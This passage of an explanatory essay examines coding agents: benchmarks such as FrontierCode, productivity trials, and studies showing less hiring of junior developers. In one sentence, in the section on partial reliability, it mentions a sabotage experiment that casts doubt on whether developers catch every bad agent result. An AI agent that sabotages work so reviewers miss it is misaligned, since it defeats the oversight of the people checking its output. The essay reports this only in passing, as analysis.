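In his late-1970s note *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that formal notation is useful because it rules out many kinds of nonsense that people write in ordinary language without noticing. He thought a machine that accepted plain English would not spare its users the effort of being precise, and would make their imprecision harder to see. For example, "should" in an agent's instructions can be read as either a requirement or a recommendation.

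Current practice gives some support to all three. Tool makers told Agarwal and colleagues that a specification should say what to build but not how. Yet an AI classifier used in the study estimated that 77.6 percent of the specifications in the sampled projects contained implementation detail, and most of these named particular functions, files or data structures. Some specifications grew larger than the code. Practitioners also said their intentions kept developing while the software took shape. These findings fit the view that specifying and coding can't be separated, but Agarwal and colleagues offer two other explanations for the detail. Developers may add it only because they don't trust agents with difficult tasks, a habit that would fade as models improve, or because the tools' templates have a place for it.

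Dijkstra's objection is the easiest to answer, at least in part. A Gherkin scenario with dates and amounts is much more precise than ordinary prose, and once someone links it to a test, the computer can enforce it. Smékal's finding that scenarios helped the agent more than general statements of the requirements is consistent with this. But each scenario covers only one case, so the code also has to handle cases that the scenarios don't cover.

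### Specifying by trying versions

Cheap code makes prototypes, the remedy Brooks proposed, much more affordable. In the offshoring example, paying the supplier for a second complete version would raise its bill to 52,000 and lower the break-even from 67.5 client days to 35. With an agent at 1,000 per version, ten complete versions instead of one would lower the break-even only from 98.75 days to 87.5. Clients of offshore firms also worked in stages, and Eini says that nobody who survived offshoring tried to outsource an entire product in one go, but these clients could rarely afford to throw a version away. Trying each version still takes the client's time, which is now most of the cost.

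Researchers interviewed for *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) hoped that quick alternative versions would help people explore requirements earlier, but the article leaves open whether this happens. Two relevant experiments seem to contradict each other. Feng and colleagues gave 12 models the same 61 tasks in three ways, with the same final requirements and tests each time. Raghavendra and colleagues gave five models 75 tasks, either with all the requirements at the start or through a simulated user who revealed them gradually.

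| Experiment | How the agent got the requirements | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | All at the start | 40.3% |
| | In stages | 51.6% |
| | In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, two best models | All at the start | 48.0% and 50.7% |
| | Gradually, from a simulated user | 24.7% and 26.7% |

The simulated user is the most likely reason for the difference. In the first experiment, the evaluating program's requests stated clearly what the software should do next and left out whatever already worked, so the agent could see what was still missing. In the second, the user imitated senior developers who write short, casual messages and criticise details. The agent often forgot something the user had mentioned earlier, and sometimes the user never mentioned a requirement at all. A more forthcoming simulated user raised the results of four of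 the five models by about 3 to 7 percentage points, which closes only part of the gap. The two experiments also used different tasks and mostly different models.

Together, the two experiments suggest that working in stages helps if the client can say precisely at each stage what should change and what is broken. Vague hints make things worse, and in Raghavendra and colleagues' test they also made the work two to three and a half times as expensive for the models with known costs. So the client still has to specify, but can do it in smaller pieces. That would suit the shop's manager, who could look at a working refund page and say that the date is wrong. But neither experiment tests Brooks's claim directly. The researchers fixed the final requirements in advance, and the simulated users knew them from the start. A real client changes her mind when she sees the software, and this learning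 is supposed to make prototypes worthwhile.

Repeated changes also damage the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs through three to eight rounds of new requirements. In 77 percent of the runs, the program's complexity became increasingly concentrated in functions that were already complicated. The cost per round more than doubled from first to last, and no agent passed every test on any of the 36 problems. Telling agents to write clean code improved the first version but did not slow the decline. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Feng and colleagues found that a newer one, GPT-6 Astra, solved 72 percent of their tasks with stages and failure reports, the highest score in their test. But across all the models they tested, 11.4 percent of the requirements that had worked at one stage failed at a later check.

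Developers can avoid some of this damage by treating early versions as experiments, then having an agent build the final one from a better specification. This helps with Brooks's problem, since the client learns what she wants. It helps less with Naur's, because trying out a program's screens doesn't teach anyone why the program works as it does. An agent could in principle rebuild that understanding from the code for each requested change, and Naur's test would be whether it responds intelligently to the request. Agents that pile new conditions into old functions, as in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment, don't yet pass that test reliably.

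Writing a specification may help developers even if the agent gets little out of it. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study said that correcting an agent's draft showed them what they had not yet decided. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit of spec-driven development comes from this, and they propose an experiment to test it. Developers would do the same tasks with a specification that the agent can read, with one that they write but keep from the agent, and with none. If the first two conditions produced equally good results, developers who only approve the agent's draft would be missing the most useful part of the work.

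## Which parts of the work developers still do

Developers who use spec-driven tools mostly review specifications that an agent has drafted, so the agent already makes some of the decisions. How many more it could make depends on whether it can interpret vague requests, choose sound designs and judge whether changes are good enough to accept. Benchmarks published in 2026 measure some of these abilities, and studies of developers' working time show how much their daily work has changed.

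### Short requests and unwritten rules

Most coding benchmarks give the agent a finished specification. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster replacement for part of a software library. The instructions list the features to leave out, explain how to treat unusual inputs and require the new version to be at least 5,000 times as fast. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, thinks models have become very good at following instructions like these. In its experience, models still struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

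Cognition therefore built a benchmark around short requests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which appeared in June. More than 20 developers who maintain well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Like a human contributor, the agent gets a brief description of the task and the project's general guidelines on testing and style. It must then produce a change that the maintainer would merge into the project's shared code.

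For each task the maintainer wrote down what would make the change acceptable. Some criteria are blockers, which would lead a maintainer to reject the change outright, and a change that fails one of them scores zero. Others, such as readability, only affect how high an acceptable change scores. The checks include these:

- Hidden tests establish whether the new code works and whether the old features still do.
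- The agent's own tests must fail when they run on the old code. A test for the shop's refund rule that passes before anyone has written the rule is worthless.
- Limits on the files and lines that the agent may touch catch changes that spill into unrelated code.
- An AI model reads the change and compares it with a written criterion about quality.

One task from the first version concerns a program that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to create a single function for printing them and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8, then the best model on the benchmark, consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first lines will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. It is a small example of an architectural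 mistake, because it causes no trouble until somebody wants to change the program.

The second version, from October 2026, has larger tasks and more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, for example on whether an agent that has to fix a bug in one place notices the same bug in a similar place. Cognition's own results show what this did to the scores:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
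|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The two leading models dropped far less than the others. Part of the drop must come from the size of the tasks, but the gap between models suggests that those with similar coding skill differ a lot in how well they handle what the request leaves out.

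Claude Fable 5.2 has the best published score, 49.1 percent, from Anthropic's November comparison (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1 percent in that comparison, at a lower effort setting. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later. OpenAI says Sol nearly matches Astra on this benchmark at about a fifth of the cost (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

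The share of Fable's changes that maintainers would accept must be at least as high as its score of 49.1 percent, because an acceptable change rarely earns full marks. If acceptable changes earned 80 percent of the marks on average, about 61 percent of Fable's changes would be fit to merge. It is also unclear how ordinary human contributors would score. In 80 percent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found rare cases that the merged change had missed.

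More computing doesn't close the gap. According to Franzen, Fable cost an average of $6.72 a task at its "High" setting. At the maximum setting it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the setting one step below. This would be expected if the failures came from not knowing what the maintainer wanted, although long runs can also go wrong for other reasons.

Models may have seen the public code and discussions of open-source projects in training, but companies keep theirs private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code licensed from real companies, with tasks such as getting bills right, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8 percent. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so each counts for ten percentage points, and it predates Fable 5.2. Still, billing code full of one company's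 rules is closer to what most developers work on than a public software library is.

### Asking, choosing and reviewing

A human developer who gets a vague request can ask for the missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which removed details from SWE-bench problems and let agents question a simulated user, found that models had trouble telling a vague request from a complete one. When they did ask, they got useful answers and solved up to 74 percent more problems than without asking. Those models are now old, but in the newer experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, the best models lost about half their success rate when requirements emerged in conversation. This suggests that models are still weak at drawing information out of people.

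Models seem better at choosing between proposed designs than at writing code. *SWE-Lancer* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark, uses real freelance jobs from the outsourcing site Upwork. In some tasks the model writes the code. In others it acts as the engineering manager and picks one of several freelancers' proposals, and the benchmark checks its choice against that of the manager who originally ran the job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, solved 26.2 percent of the coding tasks in the public part of the benchmark and 44.9 percent of the management tasks. Picking from a short list is easier than writing a program, and a guess is sometimes right. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that models will take over coding first and design judgement last.

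Agents can also devise their own designs if success is easy to measure. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a December 2026 benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main idea from the paper's software. An agent had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that did better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, two Gemini 4 models on 26 each and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

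These researchers were experts, and working out the key idea was the hardest part of their job. But in the papers, someone had already chosen the problem, built the surrounding software and decided how to measure a good answer. A client usually lacks these things. An agent with such a measure can try one design after another and keep the best. The shop's manager has no comparable measure for whether the refund rule belongs in the website or in a separate component, because the answer depends on what the shop will want in three years.

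That is also why tests of architecture are scarce. If architecture consists of the decisions that are hard to reverse, a test has to continue until somebody needs to reverse one. The experiment by Orlanski and colleagues came closest to this, and agents' programs became more tangled with each round of new requirements. CursorBench tests planning and code review as well as editing. Its tasks come from real sessions in the coding tool Cursor and are ambiguous by design, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. But the CursorBench leaderboard gives each model a single correctness score across all tasks, so it is hard to tell how well a model plans.

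Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's work is research, so this is indirect evidence about software, but like FrontierCode, it suggests that models that do extremely well on precisely defined problems do less well by the standards of the people who will use the result.

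Reviewing code means setting a standard and checking the code against it. Once a maintainer has written a criterion such as "every line of a warning must go through the new function", a model can apply it, and FrontierCode relies on models for some of its grading. Writing the criteria is slow. For the 150 tasks in FrontierCode's first version, it took 40 hours per task, or upwards of 6,000 hours in total, which is about three years of one person's work. Firms would not spend that much time on routine changes, so their experienced developers keep the standard in their heads and apply it as they read.

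Automatic tests are a poor substitute for that reading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review changes by AI agents that had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version of the benchmark. It reported in 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after adjusting for their rejection of some human-written changes. Most of the agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

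### What partial reliability does to a working day

These success rates can be turned into a rough estimate of how a developer's day changes. Suppose a job takes her t hours, and writing the request and checking the agent's result take r hours. With probability p the result is good enough to merge. Otherwise she throws it away and does the job herself. On average she spends

r + (1 − p)t

hours, which is less than t only if p > r/t. For a job of four hours, with one and a half hours for the request and the check, the agent has to succeed more than 37.5 percent of the time.

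| Chance that the change is good enough | Average hours per job | Share of those hours spent on requests and checks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 | 35% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 43% |
| 80% | 2.3 | 65% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 100% |

At a success rate of 50 percent, she saves half an hour and still does most of the work the old way. She becomes mainly a specifier and checker only when agents succeed on most of her jobs. Agents may already do so on simple jobs, but the hardest tasks stay in the upper rows. The calculation ignores the option of sending a bad result back with comments, which is usually better than starting again. It also assumes that she notices every bad result, but the sabotage experiment cited by Long and colleagues casts doubt on that.

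### Developers who moved towards coding

The earliest large study of how AI changes developers' tasks found a shift opposite to the one Eini expects. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied GitHub Copilot when it mainly suggested the next few lines of code. GitHub gave Copilot free to maintainers of the most popular open-source projects and used an internal ranking to decide who qualified. Developers just above the cut-off were much like those just below it, so a sudden difference in behaviour at the cut-off was probably due to Copilot.

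In a study of 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024, access to Copilot increased the share of their activity spent on coding by about 12 percent and reduced the share spent on project management, such as handling problem reports and reviewing other people's changes, by about 25 percent. Developers also worked more on their own and tried more new things. The effect was larger for less accomplished developers.

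This is economically unsurprising, because Copilot made coding more productive without automating it, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers who would rather write code than answer messages. Employees can't drop meetings as easily. The study also measures actions on GitHub rather than hours worked. Few developers still use Copilot in the form studied, so the results can't show how agents affect developers' work. But they are a reason not to assume that faster coding automatically leaves more time for deciding what to build.

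*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), another study of Copilot in open-source projects, found that less experienced contributors produced more code, but that it needed more rework to meet the project's standards. The core developers, who had to make sure it did, reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less of their own. Similarly, FINANCE's staff ended up supervising code that others had produced.

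### What people report and what the records show

The best-known warning about self-reports is METR's randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of the time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

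Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing requests, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. In the calculation above, p was too low to make up for the time spent on requests and checks. These developers also knew their projects so well that they could do the tasks quickly themselves, which made t small and the threshold high. METR had chosen a case in which AI was likely to help least.

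METR's follow-up with late-2025 tools, published in February 2026, pointed in the other direction. Developers from the original trial were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits 4 percent faster, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because developers' growing reluctance to work without AI was undermining the randomised trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and some people declined to take part at all.

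Bhati cites other trials that measured output. In one experiment, Copilot users finished a standard programming exercise 55.8 percent faster. In field trials, developers submitted 13 to 22 percent more changes a week at Microsoft and 8 to 9 percent more at the consultancy Accenture. The gains were smaller in settings closer to ordinary work. These figures don't show whether developers spent the time they saved on specification, more coding or something else.

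Company records suggest that much of the extra code has to wait for review. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers for its *AI Productivity Paradox* report (2025). Developers in teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more changes, but review time rose by 91 percent. Teams that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so AI may not be the whole cause. Still, the finding fits the other evidence that verification work is growing. No comparable record shows developers spending more hours on architecture or on talking to users.

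Surveys give a more flattering picture. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. About 80 percent used AI regularly, mostly for writing code, followed by testing and other checks, personal assistance and maintenance. Respondents reported shorter development times and better quality, but most of their teams had no objective measure of either. They expected AI to redefine their roles rather than replace them, though they have an obvious interest in that being true.

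### Anthropic's engineers

Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of self-reports with usage records. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work and were about 50 percent more productive, yet most said they could fully hand over only 0 to 20 percent of their work. About 27 percent of the work they did with Claude was work nobody would otherwise have done, such as small repairs and extra tools, so some of the time saved went into building more software.

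Many developers said they kept high-level design and decisions that called for taste or knowledge of the organisation, and delegated tasks that were dull or easy to check. One engineer estimated that more than 70 percent of the job had become reviewing and revising code. These accounts are close to the forecast that developers will become architects and checkers.

According to the session records, engineers brought Claude into design far more often in the same months that they described design as the part of the work they kept. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code use that went into designing or planning code rose from 1.0 to 9.9 percent, and the share that went into building new features rose from 14.3 to 36.9 percent. The number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to about 21, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

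Both can be true, because an engineer who asks for three designs and picks one has used Claude for planning and still made the decision, which is how Bhati describes design in agent-based development. The percentages describe what Claude was used for, not how engineers spent their time. Some interviewees expected the boundary to keep moving as the models improved. A company that sells coding agents, and whose staff are unusually good at using them, is a better guide to what may happen elsewhere than to what is typical. The records are also more than a year old, and coding agents change quickly.

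### Whether design and specification will stay with developers

The unstated constraints that Cognition lists are reusing the project's existing code, following its conventions and writing tests that catch real bugs. An agent can infer all of these if it reads the project's code carefully enough, and the leading models' advantage on the second FrontierCode suggests that they are learning to. This everyday design work takes up much of an experienced developer's attention, and agents are likely to take it over next, as they are already doing with technical design that has a clear measure of success.

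Machines have also begun to take the expert's role in the knowledge hierarchy. Franzen reports that Fable can advise a cheaper model when it gets stuck. Ide and Talamàs's objection to such arrangements doesn't apply here because the two models differ in skill. The human gets only the problems that neither model can solve.

Some of those problems don't require technical skill. Nobody can infer from the shop's code who should pay the postage on a return if the shop has never decided. An agent could propose what other shops do, but somebody has to choose and bear the cost. In offshoring, such questions went to the client's developers because the offshore team could not easily talk to the manager. An agent can talk to her directly, but without a developer she would lose a person who knows that the question needs asking, and agents are still unreliable at noticing that.

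Architecture for a whole system may take longer to hand over to agents, because mistakes show up late and a wrong choice is expensive. There is little evidence on this, and existing benchmarks have tended to stop being useful within a year or two. Design and specification are therefore better described as the work agents currently do worst than as work that will always need people.

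## Whom firms hire once machines write code

If coding agents write code well but design less well, firms should want fewer people who mostly write code and keep those who design and check. Hiring records can test this, although they don't show what developers do once hired. The most careful test so far is *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), which followed 5,414 multinational firms from January 2021 to June 2025 to see how hiring changed when a firm bought GitHub Copilot. The firms employ 45 million people, including 38 percent of American programmers. In those years Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions in a chat window, so the results may not hold for agents. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

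### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Simply comparing firms with and without Copilot would be misleading, because the firms that bought it were larger, employed more technical staff and had been hiring faster before it existed. Ideally, researchers would assign Copilot to firms at random, and GitHub's calendar provided something close to that.

All the firms already stored their code on GitHub's platform, and GitHub had set the dates of their next contract reviews before it launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. Developers in a large company can't install a new tool until lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers approve it. A contract review already brings these people together, so it is an easy time to add Copilot. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore tended to buy it earlier than a firm with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to how many programmers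 either firm needed.

A year after its review, a firm was about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and it hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole drop must come from the one firm in five that bought Copilot because of the review, and hiring at those firms must have fallen by much more than 7.6 percent. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly hiring at these firms fell by 29 percent, but this is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. The 7.6 percent estimate is more precise but only just distinguishable from zero.

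The review might also have affected hiring in other ways, for instance if firms set their budgets at the same time. Raymond and Dillon checked this by looking at accountants, who were also exposed to office AI tools and a slow market for white-collar jobs, and found that firms did not hire fewer of them after a review. Reviews before 2023 had no effect on technical hiring either, but this check is less reassuring because it covers only the first two quarters after a review, while the drop after Copilot's launch appeared mainly in the third and fourth.

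Firms cut hiring by opening fewer positions. A year after the review, they had 14 percent fewer technical job advertisements open, and filling a position took no longer than before. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in separations, which include resignations and dismissals. The average firm employed 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6 percent cut means about 16 fewer hires in a year, equal to 2 percent of the technical staff.

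### Fewer junior coders

Raymond and Dillon also looked at which jobs firms stopped filling. They used an AI model to read descriptions of jobs that started before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each job was writing, testing, explaining or fixing code. The average was 47 percent for software engineers and 5 percent for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and other products. They called the four roles with the highest averages code-intensive: software engineers, application developers, data engineers and quality-assurance engineers. The other four were infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers. Raymond and Dillon counted interns, trainees and early-career staff as junior.

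Hiring did not fall significantly more in code-intensive roles as a whole, or among juniors as a whole. It fell for juniors in code-intensive roles. Firms that bought Copilot because of their review hired about 40 percent fewer junior software engineers. Raymond and Dillon's estimates imply the following changes in the mix of technical hires:

| | Before Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hires who enter code-intensive roles | 72% | 52% |
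| Experienced hires who enter code-intensive roles | 69% | 74% |
| Juniors among hires in code-intensive roles | 57% | 45% |
| Juniors among hires in the other technical roles | 54% | 68% |

The remaining junior jobs shifted towards running servers, securing networks and similar work. People in these jobs may write few specifications. Something similar happened during offshoring, when American jobs for network administrators grew much faster than jobs for software engineers.

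Raymond and Dillon estimate that the number of experienced software engineers firms hired fell by about 15 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. They found no evidence that firms hired more of these engineers, who are the people supposed to become architects.

Firms did become choosier. Newly hired experienced software engineers had about 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. The 1.3-year figure looks too high, though the direction of the change is more believable. The figure is an average across all firms that had had a review, and only about a fifth of them had bought Copilot because of it. If those firms accounted for the whole increase, their new hires had more than six extra years, on top of the usual 8.7.

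The same caution applies to where the experienced engineers came from. Firms hired about 13 percent fewer of them from outside, while the number of positions they filled with their own staff did not clearly change. If this is right, Copilot made it harder for experienced developers to change employers, though it did not threaten the jobs they had. There is also no sign that firms moved hiring to India. The estimated drop was slightly larger there than in their home countries, but both figures are too imprecise to rule out a substantial rise or fall in India.

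### Why firms hire fewer of the people AI helps most

In experiments with coding assistants, less experienced developers usually gained the most. A firm might be expected to hire more of them as a result, but a simple formula shows why it may not. The number of people a firm needs at a given level is

L = mT/a

where T is the number of software tasks the firm wants done, m is the share it gives to people at that level, and a is the number of tasks each of them completes.

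In a hypothetical example, a firm has 1,000 tasks a month and gives 30 percent of them to juniors, who complete ten each, so it needs 30 juniors. With an AI assistant, each junior completes 12.5 tasks, and because software is now cheaper, the firm wants 1,100 tasks done. Its experienced developers also do more of the coding themselves, so the juniors' share falls to 25 percent. The firm then needs 275/12.5 = 22 juniors. It would still need all 30 only if it wanted 1,500 tasks done, 50 percent more than before.

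Raymond and Dillon can observe only hiring, not any of these three quantities. But a firm's demand for software affects its junior and experienced developers alike, so it can't explain why hiring of the two groups diverged within the same role. The difference must come from how much faster each group works or how the firm divides tasks between them.

They think the answer depends on how easily coding can be separated from the rest of a job. A junior developer often gets a well-defined task, such as building the online shop's refund rule from a list of acceptance scenarios, and somebody else can check the result. An experienced developer also writes code, but she decides whether the rule belongs in the website or in a separate component, talks to the payment company and is responsible if customers get two refunds. Copilot can do much of the junior developer's job but only part of the experienced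 developer's.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) makes a similar argument about occupations in general. Garicano and colleagues argue that because employers pay for whole jobs, which bundle tasks together, AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate those tasks, as well as on how many of them AI can do, which is what economists often count. In a weak bundle, separating tasks costs little, so AI takes over some of them and the job becomes narrower. Workers then lose out if customers don't buy much more when the product gets cheaper. In a strong bundle, the tasks have to stay together, so AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing her.

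According to Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, a job resists separation when

- one person must be liable for all of it, such as the bank employee who approves changes to payment software
- doing one task makes the worker better at another, as Brooks thought coding did for specification
- all the tasks depend on the same background knowledge, such as the unwritten habits of the shop's warehouse.

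A strong bundle protects the person who holds the job, but not necessarily her junior colleagues. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that protecting a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. Raymond and Dillon's findings fit this result better than a general rule that bundled jobs are safe. The experienced developer keeps her job and, with AI, also does work she would once have given to a junior.

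The hiring gap between junior and experienced jobs remained when Raymond and Dillon scored the coding content of each separately, which supports this explanation. Junior jobs involve somewhat more coding than experienced jobs in the same role, but that doesn't account for the whole gap. The results also don't look like an ordinary downturn, in which firms would probably have cut junior hiring in cybersecurity and infrastructure too. Still, nobody has measured how costly it is to separate the tasks in these jobs. Agents may also make the tasks easier to separate, because a team that writes its conventions and business rules into files for an agent makes some of its shared background knowledge portable, although this doesn't remove anyone's liability.

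### Payroll records and online résumés

Two other large American studies also found fewer jobs for people at the start of their careers. Both cover many occupations besides software.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed group of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

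As in Raymond and Dillon's study, the gap came from hiring, not separations. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work through tasks with AI. Experienced workers also did better in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice, which fits the idea that unwritten knowledge protects developers.

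Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and don't claim that AI caused them. The most serious difficulty with a causal interpretation is education. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points, but it halved to 9 after accounting for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree. Graduates may have faced a worse job market for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be affecting the jobs that graduates do, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The gap was also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

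Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. The May 2026 version uses online résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. They classified a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms until 2022, then fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to the others over six quarters. Senior employment at adopters kept growing as before. The decline in junior employment again came mainly from reduced hiring. Fewer juniors left these firms too, but departures fell by less than hiring.

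The decline in junior jobs began in early 2023, when few firms could have reorganised much work around AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, because it is cheaper not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. They can't test this directly, but if it is right, some of the lost jobs may come back where managers overestimated AI. That is less likely now that AI agents can do much more than the tools managers had seen in 2023.

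### Why the studies disagree

Technical hiring at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot for businesses existed. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly, and technology firms were recovering from a hiring boom during the pandemic. Even firms that did not buy Copilot during the study cut their monthly technical hiring from 2.7 percent of technical staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Attributing the whole decline since ChatGPT's release to AI would therefore exaggerate AI's effect.

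Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot caused 10 to 51 percent of the fall in technical hiring from 2022 to 2024. The low figure counts only the average effect of a contract review, and the high figure applies if every buyer reacted as strongly as those that bought Copilot because of a review. About half or more of the fall probably had other causes.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the gap between junior and experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got almost the same result after allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that unexpected changes in interest rates affected juniors at adopting firms differently from juniors elsewhere. Remote work is another possible explanation, and Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the New York Fed attributed much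 of the rise in youth unemployment to it. But allowing for remote work reduces the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only from 18 points to 15, so it explains at most a small part of that gap.

The difference between firms that adopt AI and those that don't causes more trouble. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms with similar opportunities to use AI were more likely to adopt it if, in 2022, they had been hiring for more technical and managerial ability. Such firms might have grown faster anyway. Raymond and Dillon show how much this matters by analysing their own data in three ways:

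| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm before and after it bought Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Buyers and non-buyers, before and after ChatGPT | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Firms after their review and firms still waiting | −7.6% | −1.6%, not distinguishable from zero |

In the first two comparisons, AI appears to destroy jobs when measured by hiring and to create them when measured by headcount. The buyers hired heavily in 2021 and then slowed down, so their hiring fell while their workforces stayed larger than before.

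*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the best-known study that finds no effect, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by less than 2 percent, if at all. This finding doesn't contradict the American results, because a developer who already has a job can keep her salary while her employer hires fewer graduates.

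Humlum and Vestergaard's findings on hiring are harder to reconcile. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others, which counts against AI as the cause. However, encouraging chatbot use is a much smaller step than buying a coding assistant for most of the technical staff. Faster growth at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots could also hide a decline, though the study compared how both groups changed over time to reduce this risk. Its records end in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

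They did find that work was changing within jobs. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output and fitting AI tools into their team's work. These changes are closer to the forecast for developers than any change in hiring is, but they don't appear in employment figures.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reports that earnings rose in occupations highly exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. AI may have made these workers more valuable. But average earnings also rise when firms hire fewer beginners, who earn less than other workers, so earnings can rise even as junior jobs disappear.

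### What job advertisements ask for

Firms that want developers to specify and design are likely to ask for those skills in job advertisements. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) studies American advertisements for software developers. It compares jobs that require up to three years of experience with jobs that require four or more, in the 12 months before and after ChatGPT's release.

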